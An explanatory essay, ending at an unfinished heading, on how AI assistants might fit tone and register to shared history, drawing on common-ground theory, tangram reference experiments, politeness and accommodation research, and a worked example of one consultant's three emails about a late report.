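# How AI assistants fit their tone to shared history and relationships

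## What do common ground and register mean for an assistant?

An AI assistant is a program that answers people in ordinary language and does tasks for them, such as drafting a letter or summarising a document. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learned to produce text from a vast amount of existing writing. According to Gizmodo's report on OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT, writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. Presumably much of that text goes to someone other than the person who asked for it.

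People adjust what they write to the reader. Colleagues who have shared an office for years leave out much of what a stranger would need to be told, along with most of the courtesies. Whether an assistant can do the same depends on what it knows about the people involved.

### Common ground and relationship history

Common ground is what the people in a conversation believe they share, and believe the others also believe they share. The psychologist Herbert Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, gives the case of Ken and Maggy, who agree one morning to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect the other to be there and also believe that the expectation is mutual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men know she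 is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If Betty had written to them jointly, her visit would be common ground, and Fred could ask Barney where to take her for dinner without first mentioning her visit.

Clark (1996), in *Using Language*, adopts a formal definition from the philosopher David Lewis. A proposition *p* is common ground for a group if there is some basis *b* such that:

1. every member has information that *b* holds;
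2. *b* indicates to every member that every member has this information;
3. *b* indicates to the members that *p*.

An explicit agreement is a basis of this kind because both parties know they made it and what it commits them to. The definition also excludes cases that look like agreement, such as when two people hold the same belief on different bases. Suppose a father and son both believe the father will be home at six, the father because of a note his son never read and the son because of a note his father never got. Neither has good grounds for thinking the belief is mutual, and an unopened email can cause the same problem.

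People can't observe common ground directly, so each person acts on their own estimate of it. A wrong estimate may go unnoticed until, for example, one person mentions a snail shell and the other, who had taken it for a conch, asks "What snail shell?" People catch many of these errors through grounding, the process of making sure that the other person has understood and accepted what one said.

Some common ground comes from membership of a community. Two dentists who have never met can take dentistry for granted with each other. Clark compares this communal knowledge to an encyclopedia, and personal common ground to a diary of what particular people have done or talked about together. In his account, strangers have no personal common ground, acquaintances have a little, friends have a lot, and intimates also share private matters. He imagines a spy, Connie, who learns as much about Ann as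 Ann's friend Ben knows. Connie is still a stranger to Ann, because none of that information is common ground between them. An assistant that brings up a fact its user never realised it had stored is in roughly Connie's position.

Relationship history means the past dealings between two parties, including what they agreed, how close they are and who has power over whom. It is broader than common ground. If two people remember a quarrel but disagree about who caused it, the quarrel is common ground and the blame is not, yet both will affect the next email. In *PersonaMail* (2026), a system for drafting email, the recipient factors include the type of relationship, differences in status, the need to maintain or improve the relationship, and cultural differences in directness.

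### Register and framing

A register is the variety of language suited to a situation, including its formality, vocabulary and sentence structure. The linguists Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, point out that "ok, see ya later" is an unsurprising end to a conversation but an almost inconceivable end to a textbook. They argue that the situation shapes the language people use, and they list the relationship between speaker and hearer among the influences.

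Registers differ mostly in how often linguistic features occur. Conversation and news reports both contain nouns and pronouns, but conversation has more pronouns and fewer nouns. A single "Hi" or "Dear" is therefore weak evidence of a text's register. Biber and Conrad also allow registers as broad as academic prose or as narrow as the methods sections of experimental medical articles, so a note to a colleague who already knows the news can reasonably count as one.

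Formality is the part of register that readers notice most easily, though they grade it unreliably. Peterson, Hohensee and Xia (2011), in *Email Formality in the Workplace*, asked three people to label 100 emails from the energy company Enron. Pairs of annotators agreed on 85.7% of emails when choosing between formal and informal, but on only 43.5% when choosing among four grades. Careful readers will therefore often disagree about whether an assistant sounds slightly too stiff.

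Framing is what a message presents as new, already agreed, a favour or due, and it depends on what the writer takes for granted. Stalnaker (2002), a philosopher of language, treats common ground as presumed background information and stresses that what speakers presuppose changes during a conversation. For example, Monday's news is background by Wednesday. Promises also change the background. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that if Barney tells Betty "I'll feed the cat", it becomes common ground that he has taken on the job. Betty can then write "thanks for feeding the cat" as a friendly acknowledgment. If Barney had promised nothing, the same words would be a request that falsely presents the job as agreed.

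### One late report

Marta, a consultant, has a market report due on Tuesday 9 June. A supplier sent its figures late, so the report won't be ready until that Friday. She has to tell three people.

Ms Lindqvist is a new client, and they have exchanged a contract and little else:

> Dear Ms Lindqvist,
>
> I am writing about the market report, which we agreed to deliver on Tuesday 9 June. One of our data suppliers sent its figures late, and the report will now reach you on Friday 12 June. I apologise for the delay. If this affects your own plans, please let me know and I will send the finished chapters ahead of the rest.
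>
> Kind regards,
> Marta Reyes

Tom has worked with Marta for five years and was sitting beside her when the supplier rang:

> Friday it is, as feared. Will shout when it's in.

Daniel is Marta's manager. Last week they quarrelled because she had missed another deadline without warning him:

> Hi Daniel,
>
> The market report will be ready on Friday 12 June, three days after the date we set. The supplier's figures only arrived this morning and I need the extra time to check them. I wanted you to hear this from me today. The first two chapters are finished if you would like to see them now.
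>
> Marta

The level of formality is easy to see in the greetings, the full sentences and the missing subject in "Will shout". The message to Daniel is unusual because he and Marta are on first-name terms, and in a normal week she might have sent him two lines. The quarrel has made her more careful than his rank or their acquaintance would.

How much Marta repeats depends only partly on what the reader already knows. She gives Ms Lindqvist the subject, the old date, the new date and the cause, because a new client may not have any of this in mind. She gives Tom only the new day, without even using the word "report". Daniel knows the original date because he set it with her, but Marta repeats it anyway, since leaving it out would look like glossing over the delay.

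The client's letter frames the delay as a departure from an agreement, for which an apology is due. "As feared" presents it to Tom as something they both saw coming. Daniel is told it as news, and promptly, because the quarrel was about promptness. A breezy "as you know" to him would be false and would probably restart the argument.

Swapping the messages would cause two different kinds of mistake. If Marta sent Ms Lindqvist the note meant for Tom, "as feared" would refer to a fear the client never had. This is false common ground, which means treating something as agreed when the other party never accepted it. If she sent Tom the letter meant for the client, every word would be true, but he would wonder what he had done to annoy her.

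Office email partly supports the pattern. Peterson and colleagues trained a classifier on 400 hand-labelled Enron emails and ran it over the rest. It matched the human label about 81% of the time. It classified 24.4% of emails as informal when the sender had written to the recipient up to ten times, and 37.5% when the sender had written more than a hundred times. The increase appears only among heavy correspondents (the rate for 11 to 50 emails was 23.7%), and the top group had only 21 pairs of people. Emails containing a request were informal less often than other emails (19.0% against 28.6%).

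Rank had a less consistent effect. People were informal in 15.6% of emails to someone four or more ranks above them and 31.6% of emails to someone four or more ranks below, but the rate for recipients two ranks above was 30.9%, which the researchers could not explain. They also could not identify people who had recently fallen out, so the message to Daniel is based only on ordinary experience.

### Whose history it is

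Marta could use an assistant in two ways here, and they pose different problems.

She might tell the assistant on Monday that trouble with the supplier has delayed the report, then ask on Wednesday for help reordering the chapters. She and the assistant now share the relevant history. A good reply on Wednesday would help with the chapters without asking why the report is late or opening with a summary of Monday's conversation.

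Clark's 2025 article, however, casts doubt on whether a program can have common ground with anyone. According to Clark, chatbots have no childhood, hometown or friends, which limits the personal common ground they can establish, and people deal with them by acting on the pretense that they are real agents of an unusual sort. But Clark also calls conversation the paradigmatic setting for personal common ground, and a user and an assistant do converse. Their common ground therefore seems to consist of their past exchanges, for as long as the assistant has access to them, and little else.

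Alternatively, Marta asks the assistant to write to Ms Lindqvist, Tom or Daniel for her. The shared history is then between Marta and the recipient, and the assistant took part in none of it. Developers did not design assistants mainly for this case. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such systems involving other people. They note that standard chat formats put all human input under a single "user" role. They recorded the other person's part 123 times, and in 41 cases that person was dealing with the user through an assistant's text or actions. Because they selected studies that reported a risk, the count does not measure how often such messages go wrong, but it does show that the situation is common in the research.

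### How history reaches the model

Tom remembers the supplier's phone call, but a language model has to work from what it learned in training and the text that the surrounding software gives it for each reply. Training supplies something like Clark's encyclopedia, including a good idea of how people generally write to clients and managers. The diary has to be supplied as text, which comes from three places.

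One source of common ground is the current conversation. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a paper on erasing what assistants remember, represents this as a sequence of messages alternating between the user and the model. When the user wants a message written to a third person, the conversation is often the only source, and the user has to type in any background. Many people include very little. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026), a study of students who used AI to email their instructors, found that students now work out how to frame the message while writing the prompt, "if at all". Some sent the draft unchanged and others replaced a few sentences, but none reworked the whole message. If Marta types only "tell Daniel the report will be three days late", the model has no information about their quarrel. Access to her mailbox could provide more context, but it wouldn't include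 an argument they had in a corridor.

The company that deploys the model adds its own instructions before the conversation, and these can set the assistant's role and tone. *HUSH-Bench* (2026), a research test of how chat agents handle sensitive history, uses unusually specific instructions of this kind. They tell the model to match samples of one assistant's style, including its openings, sentence length and slang, and to avoid "a generic empathetic-listener voice". The test also supplies a "relational baseline" and the session so far. A company normally writes one set of instructions for many users, so it can ask for warmth or brevity but cannot tell the model anything about Marta and Daniel.

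Persistent memory is information an assistant stores from one conversation and retrieves in later ones. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps: the system writes a memory from the interaction history, retrieves part of it when a new request comes in, and the model then chooses what to do. Parts of the history can be lost at any step. In the paper's experiments, the retrieval-based systems passed the model just five entries. Most current designs store facts, preferences and events, but do not explicitly record who proposed an arrangement or whether the other party accepted it. Without that record, a memory holds personal information about the user but no reliable account of the common ground between user and assistant.

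When none of these sources describes the reader, the tone comes from training. A language model is first trained to predict text, then instruction-tuned on examples of requests and suitable responses until it behaves as an assistant that follows requests. Chen, Lu and colleagues observe that this optimises the response to one user in one conversation. The model's default register is the one it uses when nothing in its input calls for another, and Marta's one-line request about Daniel contains little that would call for a different one.

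## How does shared history shorten what people say to each other?

Marta's note to Tom about the late report is ten words long. Her letter to Ms Lindqvist is 62 words long without the greeting and sign-off, and much of the difference is information that Tom already has. Psychologists have studied this kind of shortening since the 1960s, mostly by asking two people to talk about the same objects repeatedly. They have measured quite precisely how much people leave out and what has to happen between them first, but they still disagree about how speakers do this.

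### What can go unsaid

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics*, Stalnaker treats common ground as a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. The set contains every world in which everything the parties presuppose is true. Suppose Marta and Ms Lindqvist presuppose only that the report will arrive some time in June. The set then includes worlds where it arrives on the 9th, the 12th and the 30th. When Marta writes that it will arrive on 12 June and Ms Lindqvist accepts this, the worlds with other dates drop out, and both can presuppose that date from then on.

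Repeating the date to Ms Lindqvist an hour later would seem odd because it would tell her nothing new. Saying "as feared" would wrongly treat it as common ground that she expected a delay, since nothing she has accepted establishes that.

*Changing ideas about reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) cites the maxim of quantity from the philosopher Paul Grice, who Stalnaker believes is the source of the expression "common ground." Under this maxim, speakers should be as informative as the occasion requires and no more so. How much they need to say depends on what the listener already knows, so they need some way to judge that.

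In an example from *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981), Ann wants to ask Bob about "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", meaning *Monkey Business*. The early newspaper, which they read together, wrongly listed *A Day at the Races*. If only Ann has seen the correction in the late edition, Bob will think of the wrong film. Even if Bob has seen the correction too, and Ann knows this, he may still think of the wrong film if he doesn't know that she has seen it, because he believes she has only the early listing to go on. Clark and Marshall keep adding complications, and each one requires another layer of Ann knowing that Bob knows that Ann knows. Nobody could check an endless series of layers in the few seconds it takes to choose a phrase.

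Their solution is that people look for a single piece of evidence that would justify every layer at once. This is the "basis" in Lewis's definition of common ground. If Ann and Bob had read the correction together, she would need nothing more. Clark and Marshall sort the evidence by source, and each source obliges the speaker to make certain assumptions:

| Source | Example | What the speaker assumes |
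|---|---|---|
| Shared community | Two people at Stanford talk about "the library" | Each knows the other belongs, and everyone who belongs knows the place |
| Shared surroundings | Two people look at a candle on the table between them | Both are paying attention at the same time, and both are rational |
| Earlier talk | "I bought a candle yesterday", and later "the candle" | All of that, and the listener understood the words and can recall them |
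| A mixture | "I bought a candle yesterday, but the wick had broken off" | The listener also knows that candles have wicks |

Clark and Marshall consider shared surroundings the strongest evidence of shared knowledge, because they require the weakest assumptions. Marta can safely use "as feared" with Tom because he was sitting beside her when the supplier rang. Most of what she shares with Ms Lindqvist comes from earlier conversations, which help only if Ms Lindqvist took them in.

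### How something said becomes shared

*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) builds on Stalnaker's account with a model of how people make sure of this. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) explains the model through a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no.

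Alan's question is a presentation, the words he offers for Barbara to consider. In the acceptance phase that follows, she gives him evidence that she understands. Clark and Brennan distinguish four states she might be in. She might not have noticed that he spoke, noticed without hearing him correctly, heard the words without understanding what he meant, or understood. Her echo suggests that she heard the last phrase correctly but did not yet understand it. They can treat the question as asked only when she begins to answer it.

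Listeners can show they understand with a nod or an "uh huh", a relevant next turn, or continued attention. If every "uh huh" needed an "uh huh" in return, the conversation could not move forward. A relevant next turn avoids this problem because, like Barbara's "no", it shows understanding and continues the conversation at the same time.

How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. They aim for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. Tom needs only a rough understanding of "Will shout when it's in", but he has to get a bank account number exactly right.

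Marta's message to Ms Lindqvist only proposes a new date. Until Ms Lindqvist replies or acts on it, a draft that begins "As agreed" would assume too much.

Clark and Brennan also revise the old idea that speakers put as little effort as they can into producing a complete and readily understood utterance. Real speakers are short of time, make mistakes and often don't know what the listener knows. Offering a rough phrase and letting the listener ask about it can take less effort. They therefore adopt the principle of least collaborative effort, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) proposed in *Referring as a collaborative process*. Under this principle, participants try to minimise the work that both do between the start of a contribution and its acceptance. Once a pair has accepted a phrase, reusing it takes little effort for either of them.

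Davies (2006) tested this principle by coding dialogue for the effort participants put into what they said. The results favored least individual effort over least collaborative effort. If that is right, some messages are short because the writer is saving themselves effort. Marta's ten-word note to Tom saves time for both of them, but the same note to Ms Lindqvist would save only Marta's time and leave the client to work out what it meant.

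### What pairs of people do in experiments

In 1964 Krauss and Weinheimer found that people who referred to the same figure repeatedly tended to shorten their phrases for it, but only if the listener could reply. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs adapted their task to see how the shortening happens. Eight pairs of Stanford students took part, with a screen between the partners. Each student had the same 12 tangrams, which are abstract figures made from simple shapes. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

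One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round it was "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and eight in the sixth. Most of the drop came between the first two rounds. Directors also took fewer turns per figure, down from 3.7 to about one.

Some of the words that disappeared in later rounds had been corrections and requests for more description. Directors corrected themselves 85 times in the first round and six times in the last. Matchers asked for more description on 36% of the figures in the first round. The simplest exchanges, in which the director named a figure and the matcher accepted it straight away, rose from 18% of cases to 84%. The pairs had mostly gained a set of phrases they could use without further clarification.

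Descriptions also got shorter within a round because fewer figures remained to choose from, but this effect was much smaller by the last round. In the opening round, the number of words fell by 4.6 with each successive position. In the last round it fell by only 0.4, although the choices ran out at the same rate. By then the directors were relying on phrases the pair had already accepted.

People can also start from knowledge they share as members of a community. Isaacs and Clark (1987) asked pairs to arrange pictures of New York landmarks, where only some participants knew the city. Partners usually worked out within a few exchanges how much the other knew. New Yorkers could use just a landmark's name with each other but had to describe the picture to an outsider. They often gave the name as well, which the outsider could then use. Sacks and Schegloff (1979), in *Two Preferences in the Organization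 of Reference to Persons in Conversation*, found similar habits in how people refer to others. Speakers prefer to use a single expression, and one that the listener will recognise, such as a name. They sometimes introduce a name the listener doesn't know so that they can use it later.

Shared history does not always lead to the shortest possible phrase. Brennan and Clark (1996) had pairs match pictures of everyday objects. When the set included several shoes, a speaker might have to say "the pennyloafer". When a later set contained only one shoe, "the shoe" would have been enough, but speakers often kept saying "pennyloafer" to the same partner. With a new partner, they were more likely to go back to "the shoe". Brennan and Clark call a pair's temporary agreement on how to refer to something a conceptual pact. Such a pact can break Grice's maxim of quantity, because the pair keep giving detail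 they no longer need.

Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2020) collected more than 15,000 utterances from pairs playing a tangram game. Each pair settled on stable names for the figures, but these names differed greatly between pairs. Speakers tended to drop whole phrases after the listener had responded positively. The words they kept were often those that had best distinguished the figure from the others at the start. This fits the idea that people shorten a description once they have evidence that it worked.

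In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) asked whether a pact applies only to the thing it was made for. If "the ice skater" works like a personal name, it should not help partners describe a different figure. The researchers had each partner in 151 pairs describe 20 tangrams alone. The pairs then played a matching game with ten other tangrams, and afterward the partners described the first 20 again. In the game, five figures were the target in every round and the other five only once. Partners became quicker and used fewer words mainly for the repeated figures, whereas tiredness or practice would have shortened the descriptions of both kinds.

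After the game, partners also described figures they had never discussed in more similar ways than before. The change was small but reliable, about 0.03 on a similarity scale that runs up to 1. People also reused wording from the game more readily for figures that looked more like the ones they had discussed. The gain in similarity between partners' descriptions was not significantly larger for those figures, although Ji and colleagues put the probability that it was larger at 0.94. Some of the gain may therefore come from partners picking up each other's general way of describing shapes. Either way, their agreement extended to new figures, which a name for a single figure would not do. Similarly, colleagues who have a word for one kind of awkward client can probably use it for the next one without explaining it.

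Ji and colleagues suggest that such results could help in designing AI systems that learn to coordinate with people. Researchers now run similar games with language models as partners.

### When repetition is worth the words

Someone who relies on an earlier conversation has to assume that the listener can recall it, and a reminder makes that assumption safer. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, an expert helping a novice put together a pump says "the small blue cap we talked about before?" and waits for a "yeah" before saying what to do with it.

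The expert's phrase repeats old information and also marks it as old. Clark and Bangerter, following the linguist Michael Halliday, note that speakers distinguish information they think the listener already has from information they present as new. Marta can write "The report is coming on Friday, as we agreed", which reminds Ms Lindqvist of the date without presenting it as new. If she wrote "I am pleased to inform you that the report will arrive on Friday", she would repeat about as much, but Ms Lindqvist might wonder whether Marta had forgotten their last exchange.

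Confirmations help catch errors in details that have to be exact. In a study of British calls to directory enquiries, Clark and Schaefer found that customers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. Operators often did the same with names and addresses. Two speakers may also want different amounts of checking. Clark and Brennan describe a father who, while teaching a five-year-old a game, keeps testing the child's understanding long after the child is satisfied.

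Email calls for more restating than speech does, even between people with the same history. The reader gets the message after a delay, perhaps with many others in between, and has to imagine the context and remember what the message is answering. Clark and Brennan point out that this is hard even with a subject line. Because replies are slow, people also try to get more done in each message. In conversation, Marta could say "it's Friday" and explain if she got a puzzled look. In an email to Ms Lindqvist, it makes sense to name the report and give the full date. But the reader can look back at an email, so one clear statement may be enough for the whole thread.

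The time since people last spoke presumably matters too. A recap that would irritate someone an hour after a meeting may be welcome three months later. The classic experiments are little help in finding when this changes, since all six tangram rounds together took about 25 minutes.

### Do speakers keep track of their partner?

This fits the idea that people choose their words according to what their listener knows. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, call this audience design. But a director who says "the ice skater" might just be reusing a phrase that comes easily to mind.

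The psychologist Boaz Keysar argues in *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997) that information two people share is also information the speaker has, so an experiment in which shared information and the speaker's own information grow together can't separate their effects. To show that common ground matters, in his view, an experimenter has to keep the information the same and vary only whether both people share it.

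The tangram experiment cannot separate the effect of the pair's common ground from that of the director's own familiarity with the figures, because both grew in every round. The comparison by Ji and colleagues between repeated and unrepeated figures has the same problem, since each participant had the same partner throughout. Krauss and Weinheimer's result is harder to attribute to repetition alone, because speakers whose listeners could not reply also referred to the figures repeatedly but did not shorten their phrases in the same way.

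Several accounts try to explain this shortening without assuming that speakers keep a detailed model of the listener. Pickering and Garrod (2004) argue that much of it comes from priming, where hearing or using a word makes it easier to use again. People in conversation therefore settle on the same words more or less automatically, and work out what the other person knows mainly when something goes wrong. On this view, speakers should reuse recent wording whoever is listening.

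Keysar thinks speakers start from their own perspective and then adjust if they have time. Keysar and William Horton asked people to describe moving shapes to a listener. The speakers could also see another shape for comparison, and were told whether the listener could see it. Speakers who weren't rushed relied on the comparison more when they thought the listener could see the other shape, while those under time pressure relied on it equally in both cases. This is what we would expect if speakers take account of the listener in a later step, which they skip when rushed.

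Horton and Richard Gerrig (2005) proposed that a conversation partner acts as a memory cue. Seeing someone brings to mind what you have talked about with them, which could make the right wording more available. If so, people should adapt better when they associate a subject with one person than when they have discussed similar things with several. In their experiment, speakers described picture cards with two partners. They adapted better when each partner had dealt with separate categories of picture than when the categories were mixed between them.

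Brennan and Clark's experiment, in which speakers changed partners, is evidence that priming is not the whole explanation. The speaker has said "pennyloafer" just as recently whether the listener is the old partner or a new one, yet the wording tends to differ. Memory cues could still explain this, because a new partner would be a poor reminder of a phrase the speaker used with somebody else. Horton and Gerrig's result favours memory cues, but a defender of audience design could answer that any model of a partner has to be stored in memory, and that people will naturally mix up two similar models.

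The two sides agree more than their argument suggests. Clark and Marshall thought it implausible that people normally reason through layers of who knows what, and proposed that people store shared knowledge as a single item backed by an event they can remember. Clark's 2025 article bases personal common ground mainly on episodic memory, the memory of one's own experiences. The two sides still disagree about how early in planning an utterance speakers consider the listener, and how often they do so deliberately.

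On balance, the evidence suggests that people do adapt to particular partners. Much of this adaptation seems to come from ordinary memory of past dealings, and people think deliberately about the other person when they have time or when something has gone wrong. Speakers in a hurry will therefore tend to err by assuming that the listener shares their knowledge. Email writers can correct this mistake because nobody notices if they pause before sending. If Marta had hurriedly written "as feared" to Ms Lindqvist, she could have reread the message and removed the phrase.

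## How do people signal their relationship through formality and politeness?

If Marta removed "as feared" from her letter to Ms Lindqvist, she would no longer assume knowledge that Ms Lindqvist lacks. The greeting, full sentences and apology would remain. They don't inform Ms Lindqvist about the report, but Marta uses them to show how she sees their relationship. English gives her some freedom in this, but in many languages the grammar requires writers to choose a level of formality.

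### Familiar and polite pronouns

If Marta wrote in French, she would call Tom *tu* and Ms Lindqvist *vous*, which both mean "you". German has *du* and *Sie*, and English once had *thou* and *you*. In *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity*, Brown and Gilman (1960) write T for the familiar pronoun in any language and V for the polite one, after the Latin *tu* and *vos*. They trace the choice between T and V to two features of a relationship, power and solidarity.

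"The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity" defines power as the ability to control what another person does. Power is one-sided, and so were the pronouns that expressed it. A medieval nobleman said T (the familiar "you", like French *tu*) to a commoner, who answered with V (the polite "you", like *vous*). Solidarity is closeness based on something two people have in common, such as a family, a profession or a political party. It is mutual, so two people who share enough both say T, and two people who share little both say V. Frequent contact leads to a mutual T only if the two people discover or develop a similar outlook.

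In some relationships power and solidarity call for different pronouns. A customer has power over a waiter, which calls for T, but may never have met him, which calls for V. A child is close to a parent, which calls for T, but the parent has power over the child, which calls for V. Well into the nineteenth century people settled such cases by power, so the waiter said V to a customer who called him T. Brown and Gilman found that solidarity had since largely taken over. They gave a questionnaire to foreign students in Boston in 1957 and 1958. For six such relationships, only 11% of the French answers, 12% of the German and 27% of the Italian followed the old unequal pattern. In the rest, both people would use the same pronoun. The answers came from 50 Frenchmen, 20 Germans and 11 Italians, all from upper-middle-class families, so the results may not hold for other classes.

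Power still affected who could suggest switching to T, and the suggestion came more gracefully from the older person or the employer. English speakers have a similar problem with first names, but they can put it off. Brown and Gilman describe people with new doctorates who feel presumptuous calling their former teachers by first name and stiff calling them "Professor", so for a while they avoid names and say only "you". A French speaker can't do this, because even the verb ending shows whether the speaker means *tu* or *vous*.

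### Face and the weight of a message

Pronouns are only a small part of politeness. People also apologise, joke, hint and add phrases such as "if you have a moment". Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, try to explain why speakers of different languages do this in such similar ways. (Penelope Brown is a different person from Roger Brown, who wrote with Gilman.)

Brown and Levinson's explanation starts from face, a person's public self-image. The University of Southampton's *Social interaction and face* explains that they took the term from the sociologist Erving Goffman, and that it is close to the everyday expressions "save face" and "lose face". They divide face into two wants: negative face, the want to act without other people imposing, and positive face, the want for approval and appreciation. A request puts pressure on the hearer's freedom, a criticism withholds approval, and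 an apology can damage the speaker's own face. Brown and Levinson call these face-threatening acts. Marta's news is also one, because it disrupts Ms Lindqvist's plans and Marta has to admit that she has missed a date.

A person with something face-threatening to say has five options. Hong Kong Polytechnic University ranks them from the most threatening to the least:

1. Say it baldly, with no softening.
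2. Soften it with positive politeness, which emphasises closeness or appreciation.
3. Soften it with negative politeness, which reduces the imposition or gives the other person room to refuse.
4. Say it off record, as a hint.
5. Don't say it.

According to Brown and Levinson, people choose a safer option as the threat becomes more serious. They estimate how serious it is with a formula:

**W = D + P + R**

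W is the weight of the face-threatening act, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act is in their culture.

Suppose each factor runs from 1 to 5, so that W runs from 3 to 15. The cut-off points and scores below are made up.

| Total W | Strategy | What Marta might write |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | Bald | "The report will be ready on Friday." |
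| 6–8 | Positive politeness | "Our favourite supplier has been late again, so we'll have the report on Friday." |
| 9–12 | Negative politeness | "I am sorry to disturb your plans, but the report will not be ready until Friday." |
| 13–14 | Off record | "The supplier's figures only arrived this morning." |
| 15 | Don't say it | Nothing |

Marta can now score her three readers, with Daniel scored twice to show the effect of the quarrel.

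| Reader | D | P | R | W | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Bald |
| Daniel, in a normal week | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | Positive politeness |
| Daniel, after the quarrel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | Negative politeness |
| Ms Lindqvist | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | Negative politeness |

These totals roughly match what Marta wrote. Her letter to Ms Lindqvist apologises and offers to send the finished chapters early, which reduces the imposition. Her note to Tom is nearly bald, though "as feared" shows slight positive politeness by referring to a worry they share.

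The quarrel is harder to score because the formula has no term for it. The table raises R from 2 to 4 because a second missed deadline is more serious than a first. Raising D from 2 to 4 instead, because the quarrel has made Marta and Daniel less close, would give the same total of 9 but call for a different email. If they had become more distant, she might write "Dear Daniel" and keep to formal sentences. If the lateness is the problem, she should keep the usual greeting and explain herself more fully, as she did. The writer therefore needs to know which factor has changed as well as the total.

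The formula also leaves out the need to be clear. The University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) points out that listeners cannot hold an off-record speaker to one meaning. Speaking off record protects face but is a poor way to announce a new delivery date. Ms Lindqvist might read that the figures arrived this morning and conclude that the report is on schedule.

The Enron emails only partly fit the formula. Requests were less often informal, as would be expected with a larger imposition (R), but the recipient's rank, which should raise their power (P), had no consistent effect.

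### Adjusting to the other person's style

In Brown and Levinson's account, a writer chooses a politeness strategy based on the relationship. People also respond to how the other person talks. The social psychologist Howard Giles developed communication accommodation theory to explain this, and *Language style as audience design* (Bell, 1984) summarises it. The main idea is that speakers want approval, so they make their speech more like their listener's, which is called convergence. Experiments have found convergence in accent, speed and pausing. Speakers who converge too much may seem patronising or ingratiating.

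People sometimes converge on a style that their listener doesn't use. Bell describes an experiment by Leslie Beebe in which Thai speakers talked to two interviewers, one ethnic Thai and the other ethnic Chinese. Both interviewers were native speakers of standard Thai, but the participants used more Chinese-influenced vowels with the ethnic Chinese interviewer. They were adjusting to what they expected from her background, which made their speech less like hers.

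Bell extends the idea of accommodation to everyone who might be listening, and calls this audience design. Clark and Murphy had used the same term for choosing words according to what a listener knows, but Bell applies it to style, particularly pronunciation. The addressee influences a speaker's style most, followed by people who are in the group but not addressed, and then by people the speaker merely knows are within earshot. People copied in on an email are roughly like group members who aren't addressed.

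Bell developed the theory partly to explain recordings of New Zealand radio news. Newscasters who worked for more than one station in the same studios changed their pronunciation depending on the station, sometimes several times a day. They were doing the same job in the same place, so Bell concluded that they were adjusting to each station's audience.

Nikolas Coupland recorded an assistant in a travel agency, and Bell calculated from the recordings how far she moved from her usual pronunciation towards her clients'. With clients from the three classes below her own, she went about 55% of the way on average. With clients from the two classes above, her shifts were small and inconsistent, and half of them were away from the clients' pronunciation. Bell thinks she adapted so much because it was her job to win business.

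When contact with customers is too brief for staff to adapt to each one, they may settle on a style that suits the typical customer. Bell reinterprets William Labov's study of three New York department stores in this way. Labov recorded whether sales staff pronounced the *r* in words such as "fourth". The pronunciation followed the status of each store's customers, and the difference between stores was about twice the difference between staff of different ages or races.

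Speakers may also keep their own style or move away from their listener's. In referee design, Bell's term, speakers adopt the style of an absent group whose opinion matters to them. Suppose Ms Lindqvist starts filling her emails with jokes and exclamation marks. Marta might stay measured because consultants in her firm write to clients that way, and because a joke about a late report may make a client wonder how seriously the firm takes the delay. She can be friendly without copying Ms Lindqvist's style.

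### What changes as people get to know each other

Bell argues that status matters most between strangers and matters less as a relationship gets stronger. In a study by Ellen Douglas-Cowie, people from a Northern Irish village talked with an English visitor for two hours. Their speech was somewhat less standard in the second hour, as they got used to the visitor. The travel agent's speech shifted more. She dropped the *h* at the beginning of words up to 35% of the time with clients, but 60% of the time when discussing work with colleagues she knew well.

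The village study covers a single conversation, the travel agency study compares different listeners, and the Enron email study compares different pairs of people. None of them follows the same two people for months. The evidence fits the idea that people become less formal as they get closer, but it shows little about how quickly this happens, or whether it happens gradually or at particular moments.

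Informal language can also signal either closeness or the speaker's higher status. Bell notes that the travel agent spoke to her colleagues much as she spoke to her lowest-status clients. Similarly, people have used the familiar pronoun T with both intimates and inferiors. This is why a breezy note can be welcome from a friend but seem condescending from a powerful stranger.

A sudden rise in formality between friends can seem cold. Brown and Gilman argue that when someone changes how they address the same person, people attribute it to a change of attitude. In Shakespeare's *The Two Gentlemen of Verona*, the friends Proteus and Valentine call each other *thou* until they disagree about love, when they switch to *you*. Brown and Gilman's modern informants said that people almost never return to the formal pronoun after offering the familiar one, because doing so would mean a complete loss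 of esteem.

Ms Lindqvist has no reason to read anything into a formal letter from Marta, because she has only ever received formal letters from her. Tom has five years of short notes to compare such a letter with, so he would look for the factor in the formula that had gone up. Marta has no less power over him than before, and the report is no more important than it was yesterday, so he would probably conclude that she had become more distant. He would look for another explanation only if he had a reason to, such as seeing that Ms Lindqvist was copied in.

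### Does politeness peak among acquaintances?

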